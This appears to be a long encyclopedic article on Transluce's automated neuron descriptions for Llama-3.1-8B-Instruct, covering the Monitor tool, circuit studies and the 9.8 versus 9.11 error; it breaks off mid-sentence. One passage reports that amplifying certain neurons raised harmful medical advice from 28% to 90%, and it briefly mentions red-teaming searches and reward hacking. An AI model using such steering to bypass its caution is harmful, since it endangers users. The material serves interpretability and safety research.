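# Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Transluce's subject for interpretability research

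## Before October 2024: the model, the laboratory and the first neuron descriptions

In October 2024 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, published a written description of every neuron (a small internal computing unit) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that Meta had released three months earlier. Researchers remember the work mostly for showing that switching off neurons whose descriptions concerned Bible verses made the model better at identifying the larger of 9.8 and 9.11. Transluce also trained other models to search for prompts that make Llama misbehave.

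### The model

Meta introduced Llama 3.1 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. All the models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers.

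Each size comes in two versions. The base model has only been pre-trained, which means it learned to predict the next token across a corpus of about 15 trillion tokens. It does not reliably follow instructions, and may continue a question with more questions. Meta made the Instruct version by adding several rounds of post-training. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in direct preference optimisation, it learns to favour the answers that people preferred in comparisons. Post-training also includes safety training. Transluce described the neurons of the Instruct version, though some of its later experiments use the base model.

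Meta published the weights of both versions, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Research on a model's internals depends on this access. When a company offers its model only through an online service, outsiders receive text but cannot record or change the intermediate numbers computed on its servers.

Size also matters because each neuron costs money to describe. The layer sizes in Meta's paper imply fewer than half a million neurons in the smallest model, about 2.3 million in the 70-billion-parameter model and 6.7 million in the largest. The smallest was still capable by the standards of 2024. It scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, while the largest, fifty times its size, scored 96.8%.

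### What a neuron computes

The model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this list and adds it back. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. The neurons are in the MLP. The 8-billion-parameter model has 14,336 of them in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total.

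A neuron's value on a given token is a single number, its activation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Transluce's report on the neuron descriptions, give the formula:

activation = SiLU(w1·z) × (w2·z)

Here z is the residual stream just before the feed-forward block, and w1 and w2 are two lists of this neuron's weights. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results to give one number. SiLU is the function x / (1 + e^(−x)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero (its output never falls below about −0.28). So the first factor works as a gate, and the second largely determines the sign.

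Suppose w1·z = 2 and w2·z = −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × (−3), or about −5.3. If w1·z were still 2 on another token but w2·z were +3, the activation would be about +5.3. If w1·z were −2 and w2·z were −3, SiLU would return about −0.24 and the activation would be only about 0.7, because the gate would be almost shut.

The sign, or polarity, of a neuron's activation carries information, so Choi and colleagues collect and describe the two polarities separately. They show one neuron whose highest values fall on text about the eastern Sierra and east-coast beers, and whose lowest fall on text about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest.

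The layer then multiplies the activation by another fixed list of weights and adds the product to the residual stream, so a neuron with zero activation adds nothing. Setting an activation by hand changes what every later layer receives, which is why researchers can use neurons both to interpret a model and to alter its behaviour.

### Explain, simulate, score

Finding out what a neuron responds to used to mean reading through text on which it was active and guessing. That is slow work for one neuron and hopeless for several hundred thousand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure:

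1. Explain. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 text excerpts and keep the 20 on which the neuron is most active. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads excerpts together with the neuron's value on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
2. Simulate. GPT-4, now as the simulator, receives the explanation and some text, but not the real activations. It predicts the neuron's value on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
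3. Score. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the real values, over all tokens of all the scoring excerpts together.

A score of 1 means the two sets of values rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relation. Correlation ignores scale, so a simulator that predicted half of every true value would still score 1.

Most neurons are inactive most of the time, so a random sample may contain hardly any text on which a given neuron fires. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored explanations on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. The random excerpts penalise explanations that are too broad, such as "words in English", which would predict activity everywhere. The researchers also tried a more demanding test, replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much GPT-2's output changed. This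 required too much compute to run widely, so they used correlation as a proxy.

The results were weak. The average score was 0.151, which Choi and colleagues later used as their point of comparison. Slightly more than 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher, and OpenAI conceded in its summary that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Human explanations were still better than GPT-4's. Scores fell in the later layers and dropped steeply as the model under study grew, a discouraging sign for using the method on a model five times the size of GPT-2 XL.

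Even a score of this size needs careful interpretation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) re-examined OpenAI's published data for 400 of the neurons, on which GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. The files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. A rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text, and predicts activity throughout the first five excerpts, scored 0.227. GPT-4 never saw that ordering, so it did not affect GPT-4's score. But knowing which excerpts are active is evidently enough to beat that score, even without knowing which words in them matter.

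The explanations still contained some information about the neurons. When Chen gave them to a different simulator, a commercial model called Jev, it scored 0.197. The score fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the neurons.

A high-scoring explanation can predict a neuron's strongest activations fairly well and still be wrong about what the neuron does. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that fits the description and on no other text. The top-scoring explanations reached only about 0.6 on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect description. The team also intervened on the neurons and found little evidence that they carried the named concept in the model's computation.

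### Polysemantic neurons and the turn to sparse autoencoders

Some of the problem may lie with the neurons rather than with GPT-4. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share dimensions. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a unit that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles. When the unit is active, its value alone does not show which of the two is present, and a short description of one misses the other. Transluce later found something similar in Llama, where "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

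Bills and colleagues had already found a hint that neurons were the wrong unit. They had GPT-4 explain a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer, then adjusted the weights to bring the direction's real activations closer to the simulated ones, and repeated the process. In the layer they tested, directions reached an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The gap is wide, although part of it arose because the procedure optimised the same score that it reported.

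By 2024 many researchers had moved to a tool that finds such directions in bulk, the sparse autoencoder or SAE. This is a small network that one trains separately on a large model's recorded activations. It takes the list of numbers x from some point in the model, expands it into a much longer list h, and rebuilds x from h:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the W and b terms are weights that the SAE learns. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖h‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in h, which pushes most of them to zero. If training works, only a handful of entries are active on each token, and each stands for one concept. Researchers call these entries features. A larger value of the constant β gives fewer active features and a less faithful copy of x.

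Goodfire, an interpretability company, released such a tool to the public on 25 September 2024, a month before Transluce's release. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the immediate predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The company trained the SAE on the model's residual stream at layer 19, using real chat conversations, and used Anthropic's Claude to label the features. Users could chat with Llama, see which features had contributed most to a chosen token, and turn them up or down.

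Goodfire reported that many of the most influential features were hard for Claude to label, because they often fire on punctuation and on tokens that mark the structure of a chat. Some features reliably changed the model's behaviour, while others that looked much the same did almost nothing. The SAE also learned near-duplicate features, so suppressing a behaviour often meant suppressing several at once. Goodfire called superposition largely an intuition, with limited evidence outside toy models, though it counted the success of SAEs as some support. The company withdrew the demo in February 2026.

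Later work has made SAEs look less like a solution. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of them and found that the features that account for most of the activation, which an investigator is most likely to encounter, are systematically harder to interpret and more often redundant than the rest. None of this was known in October 2024, when describing raw neurons looked like a step backwards to many in the field. Transluce described them anyway, which meant it didn't have to train an SAE.

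### Transluce

Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive, and Sarah Schwettmann, the chief scientist, founded the laboratory. Transluce's *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors, notes that Steinhardt runs an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, and designed MMLU, for years a standard test of language models. Schwettmann came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had already worked on automating this kind of research, leading the work on MAIA with Tamar Rott Shaham. In MAIA, a language model runs experiments on the neurons of image models. It generates or edits pictures, checks how a neuron reacts and revises its hypothesis.

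In the founders' letter that accompanied its launch, Transluce said that tools for examining AI systems should be scalable and open. Most existing methods relied on researchers' manual labour, which Transluce proposed to train AI systems to do. It wanted the tools to be open because companies have a conflict of interest when they judge the safety of their own products. Transluce presented three first examples: the neuron descriptions, an interface for inspecting and steering the neurons, and an agent that searches for behaviours a user specifies.

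It also set out an order of work in which Transluce would first apply its tools to open-weight models in public, where others could check and improve the analyses. Transluce would then work with the leading AI companies and with governments to bring their internal assessments up to the same standard.

One reader replied under the letter that people will learn to game any metric that an evaluator releases, whereas an evaluator who runs the test as a service at least knows how many attempts a company made. This worry seems stronger for a pass-or-fail test than for a tool that displays neurons and gives no score, though a developer could in principle train against that too.

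Transluce's funding raises a second question about its independence. The laboratory is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under US law. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it received nothing from AI developers as organisations in 2025, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it came as unrestricted donations, and the policy rules out funding that would give a donor editorial control. Still, more than a third of Transluce's income came from people who work at companies it hopes to hold to account.

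The later stage of the plan is now under way. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release. On 13 November 2026, Transluce announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that some of its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI, reviewing how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers intended).

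## Describing all 458,752 neurons, and how the choice of neurons has held up, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's 2023 method produced mostly poor explanations, and testing each one was slow. Choi and colleagues used the same three steps (explain, simulate, score) but generated many candidate descriptions of every neuron and kept the best. This is practical only if scoring a candidate takes little compute, so much of their work went into building a small, fast simulator.

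### From excerpts to a description

The text came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots, and from 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Choi and colleagues divided it into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for a final test. They then ran Llama on excerpts of at most 95 tokens, 30 of which were the standard preamble that Llama's chat format puts before a user's message. For each polarity of each neuron, they kept the excerpts with the most extreme activations as exemplars.

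The explainer, at first OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, read 10 to 20 exemplars and wrote a short description. Choi and colleagues found that the explainer had trouble reading the 2023 format, which put a number after every token. They instead left the text whole and put double braces around the most active tokens, which raised scores. Giving several worked examples instead of one lowered scores, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step, though both are standard ways of improving a prompt. They suspect that both make the candidate descriptions more alike, which is a disadvantage when only the best one counts. But extra examples also lowered scores when the explainer wrote a single candidate, and the team has no explanation for that.

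Neuron L31/N8883 shows how much the candidates can differ. The name means neuron 8,883 in layer 31, which is the last layer because the count starts at zero. The exemplars for its positive polarity include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Linux bug report, and sentences in Russian and Italian. The explainer produced five candidates, shortened here:

| Candidate description | Simulation score |
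|---|---|
| Specific delimited terms, mostly technical | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The shareholder notice contains "ABLE", the bug report "NOTABUG", the Italian sentence "stabilito" (established) and the Russian one "наборов" (of sets). All four words contain an "a" followed by a "b", or the Cyrillic equivalents. The candidate descriptions based on a topic failed. The one about stability probably came from treating the right letters as a sign of meaning. With only one candidate, Transluce would have had a four in five chance of publishing a description that scored below 0.3.

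### A cheap simulator and a better explainer

As in 2023, a candidate's simulation score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The correlation here covers 25 new excerpts, which are the 20 on which the neuron is most active in the second part of the text and five random ones.

Choi and colleagues used a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finetuned only to simulate neurons, instead of GPT-4 with a long prompt. Ideally it would have learned from accurate descriptions, but people would have had to write those by hand, so the team trained it in two stages. They trained a first simulator on the real activations of about 2,100 neurons, paired with candidate descriptions of mixed quality. They then used that simulator to pick the best candidates for another 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

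The other saving came from distillation, which means training a model on the best outputs of a more expensive process. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each polarity of 2,000 neurons, then finetuned it on the top scorers. The finetuned explainer wrote 25 candidates for each polarity of every neuron, about 23 million in all, and the best went into the database. A second round of distillation produced an explainer based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored slightly higher still. Transluce published the weights of this explainer and of the simulator on Hugging Face.

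The average score of the best candidate rises with the number of candidates, k, along a power law that levels off, which has the general form

score(k) = S − c·k^(−a)

where S is the ceiling, and c and a are positive constants. A curve fitted to the first 25 candidates correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50. Most of the gain comes from the first few, so sampling alone soon becomes a poor use of money. Distillation helps more: 50 candidates from the finetuned GPT-4o-mini do as well as 150 from the original, and its ceiling is higher.

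Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 in OpenAI fees, and scoring them cost $5,174 in computing time. Together, that comes to about $0.046 per neuron for both polarities. At the same rate, the 6.7 million neurons of the largest Llama 3.1 model would cost roughly $310,000, plus the cost of running the model to collect exemplars.

### How good the descriptions are

Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with a person's. Four people tried the task, and the one with consistently higher scores, one of the report's authors, went on to describe 100 randomly chosen neurons. This annotator saw the same exemplars as the explainer and could revise a draft after seeing its simulation score. Each neuron took about three drafts and 3.6 minutes. On the test excerpts, the automatic descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. The automatic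 description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

The simulator had been trained on automatic descriptions, though, and may have favoured their style. So the team repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted in the 2023 manner without finetuning. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic descriptions won for 65 neurons. The pipeline also had the advantage of 25 candidates to the person's three. It seems to match one careful expert on this measure, but it is less safe to conclude that it beats people in general.

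The correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.38, or from about 37% of the variance in a neuron's activations to about 14%, even though the descriptions and neurons were the same both times. The score therefore depends on how it is measured as well as on the descriptions, so 0.61 can't be compared directly with the 0.151 that Bills and colleagues reported. Even the old prompt format scored above 0.151 in Transluce's setup, so some of the improvement must come from the different model, data or simulator.

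Scores also vary by depth, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising again, whereas in GPT-2 XL the later layers scored worst. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores form two clusters, which suggests that one group of neurons is easy to describe and another is hard.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Finetuning may have taught the simulator to base predictions on wording that means little to people, in which case the pipeline would favor descriptions that readers find unclear. The descriptions also cover only a neuron's most extreme activations. They found that neurons that strongly influence a particular output often have activations well below that range, where the description may not apply. Finally, a description identifies what a neuron responds to but doesn't explain how the model uses it to reach an answer.

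### Neurons as parts of a circuit

Choi and colleagues described neurons partly to avoid the need to train an SAE. They also thought that if a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, the mixture might explain some of the model's errors. The pipeline would also work on SAE features, so the method does not depend on neurons, but the usefulness of the database is limited by how useful neurons are as units of analysis.

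The first strong evidence in favour of neurons came from Transluce and Stanford, so it isn't independent. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of connected units that account for a model's behaviour on a task. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in the Llama 3.1 8B base model. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They measured m, the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form.

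To test a circuit, the researchers replace the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average over a dataset, and compute

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. They also run the reverse test, replacing only the circuit. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the same ratio should then be 0.

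Earlier comparisons had made neurons look bad partly because researchers measured the output of the MLP, where the contributions of all the layer's neurons are already mixed together. When Arora and colleagues used the separate activations before this mixing, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100.

They closed the rest of the gap by changing the method of attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the output. The simplest estimate multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. This can be misleading in a deep network, because the gradient may be quite different after a small step. They adopted RelP, which holds operations such as the SiLU gate and the attention weights fixed at their values for the current input, so that the rest of the model behaves like a weighted sum. With RelP, about 200 neurons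 gave almost perfect results on both tests, and neurons did as well as SAE features for circuits of the same size. However, subject-verb agreement is a narrow grammatical task with four sentence templates, and other tasks may need larger circuits.

A second experiment, on the Instruct model, used the 2024 descriptions. Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution, read Transluce's descriptions of them, and picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic researchers had found the same groups a year earlier in a different model, using learned features.

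The match is less surprising than it looks, because Arora and colleagues knew the categories and left out more than nine-tenths of the neurons. Some of the labels also fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has a description about words ending in "un". The steering experiments, in which the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a constant while the model ran, are better evidence. Steering changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups, all except "state". For instance, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capital of another state.

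The team could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions by scaling just one neuron, L23/N8079. The description of this neuron's negative polarity is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

### Automating the last step

Picking 23 neurons out of 257 by hand doesn't scale, and Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. In April 2026 the same team released ADAG, a system that groups and labels the neurons automatically (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each neuron in a circuit, ADAG computes which input tokens caused it to activate and which output tokens it made more or less likely. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. Transluce's explainer and simulator from 2024 describe and score the input side of each group, and Anthropic's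 Claude Haiku 4.5 handles the output side.

On the hand-made groups from the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (0.77 against 0.78), and the descriptions of outputs scored much better than the expert's (0.81 against 0.65). ADAG also found useful groups without help. When the team switched off a group that ADAG had labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability Llama gave to "Austin" fell from 96.5% to 52.7%, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

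A second test used a prompt that led Llama to give harmful medical advice 28% of the time. The user complains of "ridiculous" advice, is in a hurry and has five pills left over. ADAG found a group of 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" and seem to steer the model towards caution. Switching these off raised the rate of harmful answers to 88%, although it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%. Another group responds to "ridiculous". Doubling its activations raised the rate of harmful answers to 90%, and switching it off cut the rate to 12%. This test goes further than the Dallas example because nobody knew in advance what the analysis should find.

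ADAG also exposed a weakness in descriptions that focus on a few highlighted words. The eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In deeper layers, more of the cause lies further back in the text.

A simpler approach may be enough for some purposes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) had GPT-5 mini group a circuit's features by their written descriptions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, this recovered the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, for about five cents per question. On arithmetic, it produced only coarse labels.

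### Strong activations and the rest

Outside researchers have since compared neurons with transcoders, which many researchers prefer to SAEs for tracing circuits. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. It found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. In late layers, these copies account for about half of all feature activity. When the researchers trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons.

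One of their cases comes from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, where earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the corresponding features in transcoders, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

On Gemma 3 4B, where the pair did most of their tests, neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable across the full range of activations. Neurons also lack some fine-grained concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the pair selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each one most strongly. The transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did.

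By this result, Choi and colleagues described the stronger activations, where neurons are easiest to interpret. The descriptions in Transluce's database are therefore probably sounder than the reputation of neurons in 2024 would suggest. But Choi and colleagues left out the weaker activations, which often matter for a particular output and are where a single description is most likely to fail. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only base models and used only automated measures, so nobody has yet confirmed the pattern on the Instruct model or with human readers.

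Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, which revealed another gap in Transluce's descriptions. In the Instruct model, L28/N2760 pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, though from its inputs alone it could seem to mix computing and religion. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

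In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them to detect harmful text and to steer the model. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods.

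### The argument in late 2026

Opinion has moved towards neurons even at Goodfire, which had built its 2024 product on an SAE. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of OpenAI's 2023 work who is now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. The essay's working hypothesis is that most neurons that seem to do unrelated things are generalising in ways researchers had missed, so researchers can study networks directly. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which concluded that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

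The sparsity figures in that paper come from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the measurement to 23 open models, counting how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its predictions to stay almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. The number matters more than the share to someone who has to read the descriptions, and its growth suggests that larger models will be harder to interpret this way even if each neuron is clear.

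Neuron descriptions are becoming easier to find. In November 2026 Neuronpedia, an open-source site for exploring the internals of models, announced a release of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, with 1.3 million explanations from its community. The site includes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its home page doesn't list the nine models or mention Transluce's descriptions, so it is unclear whether the release includes the model or the descriptions.

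## Monitor and the 9.8 versus 9.11 error, 2024 to 2025

Tens of thousands of neurons may be unusually active in one short conversation, so a database of descriptions doesn't by itself explain why Llama gave a particular wrong answer. Transluce built a web interface called Monitor to narrow the search, and described it in a write-up of the same name (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), published together with the neuron descriptions. A user enters a prompt, reads the model's answer, checks which neurons were involved, then changes some of them and runs the prompt again.

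### Finding the neurons that matter

Monitor can rank neurons by activation. Neurons differ in their usual range, so it divides each activation by an extreme value that the neuron exceeds on only about one token in 100,000. A score near 1 means the neuron is about as active as it ever gets.

High activation doesn't show that a neuron affected the answer. The user can therefore pick one token of the output and rank neurons by attribution instead:

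attribution = activation × (∂ log p / ∂ activation)

Here p is the probability the model gave the chosen token, and the second factor is the gradient of log p. Suppose p is 50%. Neuron A has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.02, so its attribution is 0.06. Neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.4, so its attribution is −0.2. Setting A to zero should lower p to about 47%, while setting B to zero should raise it to about 61%, so B has the larger effect even though it is much less active. These figures are estimates, because gradients are reliable only for small changes and setting a neuron to zero may be a large one.

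*Discover What Every Neuron in the Llama Model Does* (Hagag, 2024) quotes help text from the interface that defines attribution using the probability rather than its logarithm. This multiplies every neuron's attribution for a given token by that probability, so the neurons' ranking stays the same.

Either ranking is too long to read. The AI linter groups the neurons by topic and flags groups that look out of place, such as one about terrorist attacks in a question about decimals. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, explain how the grouping works:

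1. GPT-4o-mini shortens each neuron's description.
2. An OpenAI embedding model turns each short description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm merges descriptions whose lists are close enough.
4. GPT-4o-mini writes a title for each cluster and rates how similar its members are.

This process does not check a cluster's title against the neurons' real activations. Dasdan and colleagues ran 54 moral dilemmas and related prompts through Monitor and got between 286 and 755 clusters for each. Some prominent titles just repeated the setting of the prompt. They also worked out from Monitor's source code that the default list of neurons covers the model's answer as well as the prompt. A neuron may therefore be on the list because it responded to a wrong answer that the model had already begun to write. The user has to intervene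 on a suspicious cluster to find out whether it affects the answer.

To steer the model, the user types a concept, and Monitor selects neurons whose descriptions match it. By default, it sets 500 neurons (about 0.1% of the total) to zero to suppress the concept, or strengthens 50 to promote it. The descriptions save the user from finding neurons by hand, but they also limit how precise the intervention can be.

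Meng and colleagues also demonstrated Monitor on individual prompts, one about Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, and one about two characters called Alice and Bob. They tested the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 more extensively, on more than a thousand questions.

### Switching off the Bible verses

Llama often answers 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Monitor showed clusters of active neurons about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, falling objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared, and a chapter and verse can look like a decimal.

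The Bible cluster also suggests a reason for the mistake, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Dates suggest the same reason, since 11 September comes after 8 September. Gravity doesn't explain the mistake in this way, and may have appeared only because the prompt contained "9.8".

Meng and colleagues tested the idea on 320 pairs of numbers (20 × 4 × 4). They put each pair, in both orders, into two question templates, which made 1,280 questions.

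| Neurons switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Random neurons | 54–57% |
| Bible verses | 76% |
| Three concepts together | 77% or 79% |

The write-up gives 79% in its table and 77% in its text for the three concepts. Either figure is only a small improvement on the result for the Bible-verse neurons alone.

The rise from 55% to 76% is too large to be chance. If the 1,280 questions were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The questions are variations on one another, so the true uncertainty is greater, but it would have to be many times greater to explain a 21-point rise. The error rate fell from 45% to 24%, so more than half of the errors remained.

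### What the result supports

Switching off this set of neurons changed the model's answers, while switching off random neurons did not. This is good evidence that the set contributes to the error, but weaker evidence that Llama gets the comparison wrong because it treats the numbers as Bible verses.

Meng and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The neurons may distract the model in some general way, in which case their connection with verse numbering would be a coincidence. Many also have several roles, so a neuron that Monitor selects for its Bible description may affect the answer through another role. The team also chose the concepts using the same questions it used to measure accuracy, which tends to make the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

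The random control is also limited, because most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token and switching off a random set removes little of the model's computation. A stricter control would switch off neurons that are as active on these questions as the targeted ones but have descriptions unrelated to numbering.

The number pairs allow another explanation. In every pair, the number with one decimal digit is the larger, so a model that always picked the shorter number would score 100%. Any change that shifts Llama towards shorter numbers would therefore raise its accuracy, even if it became no better at comparing decimals.

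Testing pairs such as 9.8 and 9.85 would help to separate the two explanations. The longer number in such a pair is both the larger number and the later verse, so a model that reads the numbers as verses still gets the right answer. Accuracy on these pairs should stay about the same if switching off the Bible neurons only stops that reading, but should fall if it makes the model favour shorter numbers.

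### Eleven is more than eight

A simpler explanation of the error does not involve Bible verses. Language models split "9.11" into the tokens "9", "." and "11", and "9.8" into "9", "." and "8". Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, argues that models go wrong by comparing the last tokens, and 11 is more than 8. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct makes this mistake in its written reasoning, where it concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what happens inside a model, but the example shows that the error can occur with no mention of verses or dates.

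Experiments on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Transluce's model, suggest that it handles numbers digit by digit. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) asked the model to add several numbers. About 80% of its wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the last, so an answer could be off by exactly 100. A system that stored quantities as points on a scale should instead make small errors more often than large ones. Given two whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, the model also chose the wrong one in 3% to 8% of cases, depending on the digit's position.

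Other evidence suggests that models hold more accurate information about the size of numbers than their answers show. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained to compare two numbers from a model's internal state were much more accurate than the model's own stated comparisons. The classifiers stayed accurate for longer and larger numbers, while the stated comparisons got worse. If the same holds for 9.8 and 9.11, Llama's internal state may contain the correct comparison, but something else may override it before the output.

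These accounts fit fairly well with the Bible-verse result. In verses, dates and software versions, treating "11" as a whole number gives the right order. Tokenisation could make that reading available, and neurons associated with such settings could make the model more likely to use it. But tokenisation alone doesn't explain why switching off particular neurons helps, and Transluce's test doesn't show whether those neurons cause the whole-number reading or merely accompany it.

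### A rival repair in layer 10

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) traces the error to the prompt's format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 9.11 when the question came in the model's chat format or between the labels "Q:" and "A:". It answered 9.8 when the question had no opening label and ended with "Answer:".

To find where the model processes the two formats differently, Sandoval recorded its internal values on the format that worked and copied some of them into a run on the "Q:" format. Copying everything from one of the later layers produced gibberish. Copying only the output of attention gave the right answer at layer 10 but not at layer 9 or 11. Copying in the other direction, from the failing format into the working one, produced the error.

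The paper reports this as 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100%. But Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token. Repeating the same prompt should therefore give the same answer each time, and a thousand repeats carry about as much information as one. The variety has to come from different numbers, and Sandoval tried only five pairs:

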